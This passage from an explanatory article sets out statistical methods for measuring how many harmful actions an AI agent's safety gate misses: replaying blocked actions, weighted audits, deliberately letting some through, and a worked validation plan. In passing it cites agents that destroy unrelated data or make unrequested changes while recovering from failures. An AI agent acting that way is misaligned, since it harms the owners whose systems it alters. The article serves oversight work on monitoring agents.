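Someone then has to decide which effects count as harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) replays cases in which an agent's code failed partway and the agent tried to recover. It compares snapshots from before and after the recovery and looks for three kinds of harm: applying an effect twice, destroying something unrelated to the task, and making a change that the task didn't require. It counts buying the wrong product as harm, but not adding it to a shopping cart.

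Replays can show how misleading a count of blocked calls is. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that its guard blocked 1,702 tool calls on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When the researchers replayed the runs without a guard, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. The two figures come from different numbers of runs, and 33 is a minimum, but most of the blocks probably prevented no change. For example, a blocked agent may try the same thing several times, and each attempt adds to the count.

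The company doesn't have to replay everything. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, explain how to weight a random sample when checking a program that searches medical records for a disease. The same arithmetic works for blocked actions. Suppose the company in the opening example replays a random 100 of its 400 blocked actions, and 20 do harm. Each replayed action represents 400 ÷ 100 = 4 blocked ones, so

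estimated harmful actions among those blocked = 4 × 20 = 80

miss rate = harmful allowed ÷ (harmful allowed + harmful blocked) = 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%

The standard error of the 20% share of harmful replays is

√((1 − 100/400) × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 99) = 0.035

The first factor reduces the error because the sample includes a quarter of the blocked actions. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of blocked actions is about 13% to 27%, or 53 to 107 actions, which gives a miss rate between 16% and 27%.

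### Auditing the allowed actions

That estimate assumes that the company knows about every harm among the allowed actions. To check, it could inspect a random 5,000 of the 99,580 allowed actions with no reported damage. If 2 of them turn out to be harmful, each represents about 20 actions, so there are about 40 unreported harms. The miss rate is then

(20 + 40) ÷ (20 + 40 + 80) = 43%

The gate is the same, but its estimated miss rate has more than doubled. The new estimate is also much less precise. Because the sample contains only 2 harms, the number of unreported harms could be from about 5 to 144. The miss rate could therefore be between 24% and 67%, even if the figure of 80 is exact.

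Inspectors' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items are true violations and a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items will be mistakes. In the audit above, the same error rate would add about 5 false harms to the 2 real ones. A second person should therefore check every action an inspector marks as harmful.

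Inspecting high-scoring actions more often doesn't always help. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a similar approach made estimates more precise when missed cases were concentrated at certain risk levels, but it helped little when the risk score was a weak predictor. An inspector who looks only at high-scoring actions would never find the harmful actions that the scorer rated as safe.

### Letting some blocked actions run

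Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of the payments it would have blocked go through. Manapat gives a worked example with 1 million payments, a blocking threshold of 50 and a 5% chance that a payment above the threshold goes through anyway:

| Fraud score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Fraud observed | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
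| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each payment that goes through despite a high score counts as 20 payments, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Manapat suggests letting through more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. A payment with a 20% chance of going through then counts as 5, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100.

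This gives real outcomes instead of simulated ones, but it means accepting some losses on purpose. Stripe can budget for these losses because a fraudulent payment costs a known amount of money. A company shouldn't do the same with an agent that might publish customers' records. It could let a few blocked actions run where it has tested its backups and nothing leaves the system, such as in a project folder with automatic snapshots. The results would apply only to that kind of action.

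### Staged rollout and randomized scrutiny

Companies usually introduce or loosen a gate in stages, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. But comparing harm before and after the change can mislead. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to Meta's automated review system, such as new validation rules, may have coincided with the looser threshold.

Choosing at random which teams get the new gate first would make the comparison much fairer. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend something similar for hospital models, randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. Assigning whole teams makes sense for agents too, because people who work together share databases and habits.

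A company could also randomize the level of scrutiny, for example by sending one group's actions through the reviewer model while the other group relies on a sandbox and backups. Like the randomized trial suggested for auto mode, this would compare two ways of working but wouldn't measure the scorer's miss rate. The company should run the trial only on work where it can reverse the damage, so a good result wouldn't show that the gate prevents irreversible harm.

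These trials have to be large. If the reviewer cuts the share of actions that do harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, each group needs about 47,000 independent actions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole teams together raises that number considerably.

### A validation plan for one company

Suppose a company's agents work on its code, databases and servers, and a gate already blocks every action that scores above a fixed threshold. The company wants to know what share of harmful actions the gate misses. The numbers below are invented.

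An action is harmful if it destroys, alters or exposes something against the owner's wishes, and repairing the damage would take at least an hour of work. It is seriously harmful if the repair would take 40 hours or more. The company writes down these definitions, with examples, before it looks at any results.

The company waits 90 days for damage to appear. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites research by Cabral and colleagues in which developers took from one day to more than 11 years to discover defects, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Stripe allows customers 60 days to dispute a payment. A blocked action replayed on a copy doesn't get 90 days of real use, though, so counting slow damage would add harms only to the allowed actions and make the gate look worse than it is. The main comparison therefore counts only damage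 that appears within a day, for both blocked and allowed actions. The company reports slower damage among the allowed actions separately.

To allow 90 days of follow-up for each action, developers can tune and recalibrate the scorer on actions from January to March, using outcomes known by the end of June. They then freeze the scorer and the threshold on July 1 and test them on actions from July to September. Follow-up for the last of these actions ends in late December. *IRJIT* (2022) cites a study in which ignoring the delay before outcomes are known could lead to false estimates of a model's performance.

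To grade outcomes, the company replays a random sample of both blocked and allowed actions. Graders receive the same kind of report for every action, showing the user's request and the state of the system before and after. They don't see the score or whether the gate blocked the action, since either could influence their judgment. Two people grade each action independently, a third settles disagreements, and the owner of the affected data confirms whether the result was unwanted.

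**How many to sample.** The company expects few harms among low-scoring actions, so it samples a smaller share of them and gives each one more weight:

| Group | Actions | Replayed | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,500 | 500 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Allowed, just below the threshold | 8,500 | 1,700 | 5 | 17 | 85 |
| Allowed, lower scores | 290,000 | 5,800 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
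| All | 300,000 | 8,000 | | 118 | 435 |

The estimated miss rate is (85 + 50) ÷ 435 = 31%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 18 ÷ 118 = 15%, which is far too low. Precision is 300 ÷ 1,500 = 20%, and the false-block rate is about 0.4%.

The miss rate is uncertain mainly because the replays found only one harmful action among those with lower scores. One harm in 5,800 replays is compatible with anything from about 1 to 280 harms in that group, which alone puts the miss rate between 22% and 55%. Finding about ten such harms would take 58,000 replays. If the company can't afford that many, it should publish the wide range. It should calculate the final interval by repeatedly resampling whole sessions, because actions in the same session often fail together.

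Some blocked actions can't be replayed on a copy of the system, which can't show, for example, how a customer would have reacted to an email. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem with patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of a treatment decision. It uses experts' guesses for those patients and evaluates them separately from the certain cases. The company can do the same for actions it can't replay, and also calculate the highest and lowest possible miss rates. Suppose 40 of the 500 sampled blocked actions could not run on the copy, and the 100 harmful ones were among the other 460. The miss rate is 31% if all 40 would have been harmless and 24% if all 40 would have been harmful.

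**What to report.** Besides the miss rate, the false-block rate and precision, the company publishes:

- the same figures for serious harm alone;
- the observed frequency of harm in each score band, next to the stated probability if the scorer gives one;
- how often replays of allowed actions matched what had happened live;
- how often the two graders agreed;
- the number of actions that skipped the scorer, with an estimate of the harm they did from a separate random sample;
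- the versions of the agent, the scorer and the tools, and any departures from the written plan.
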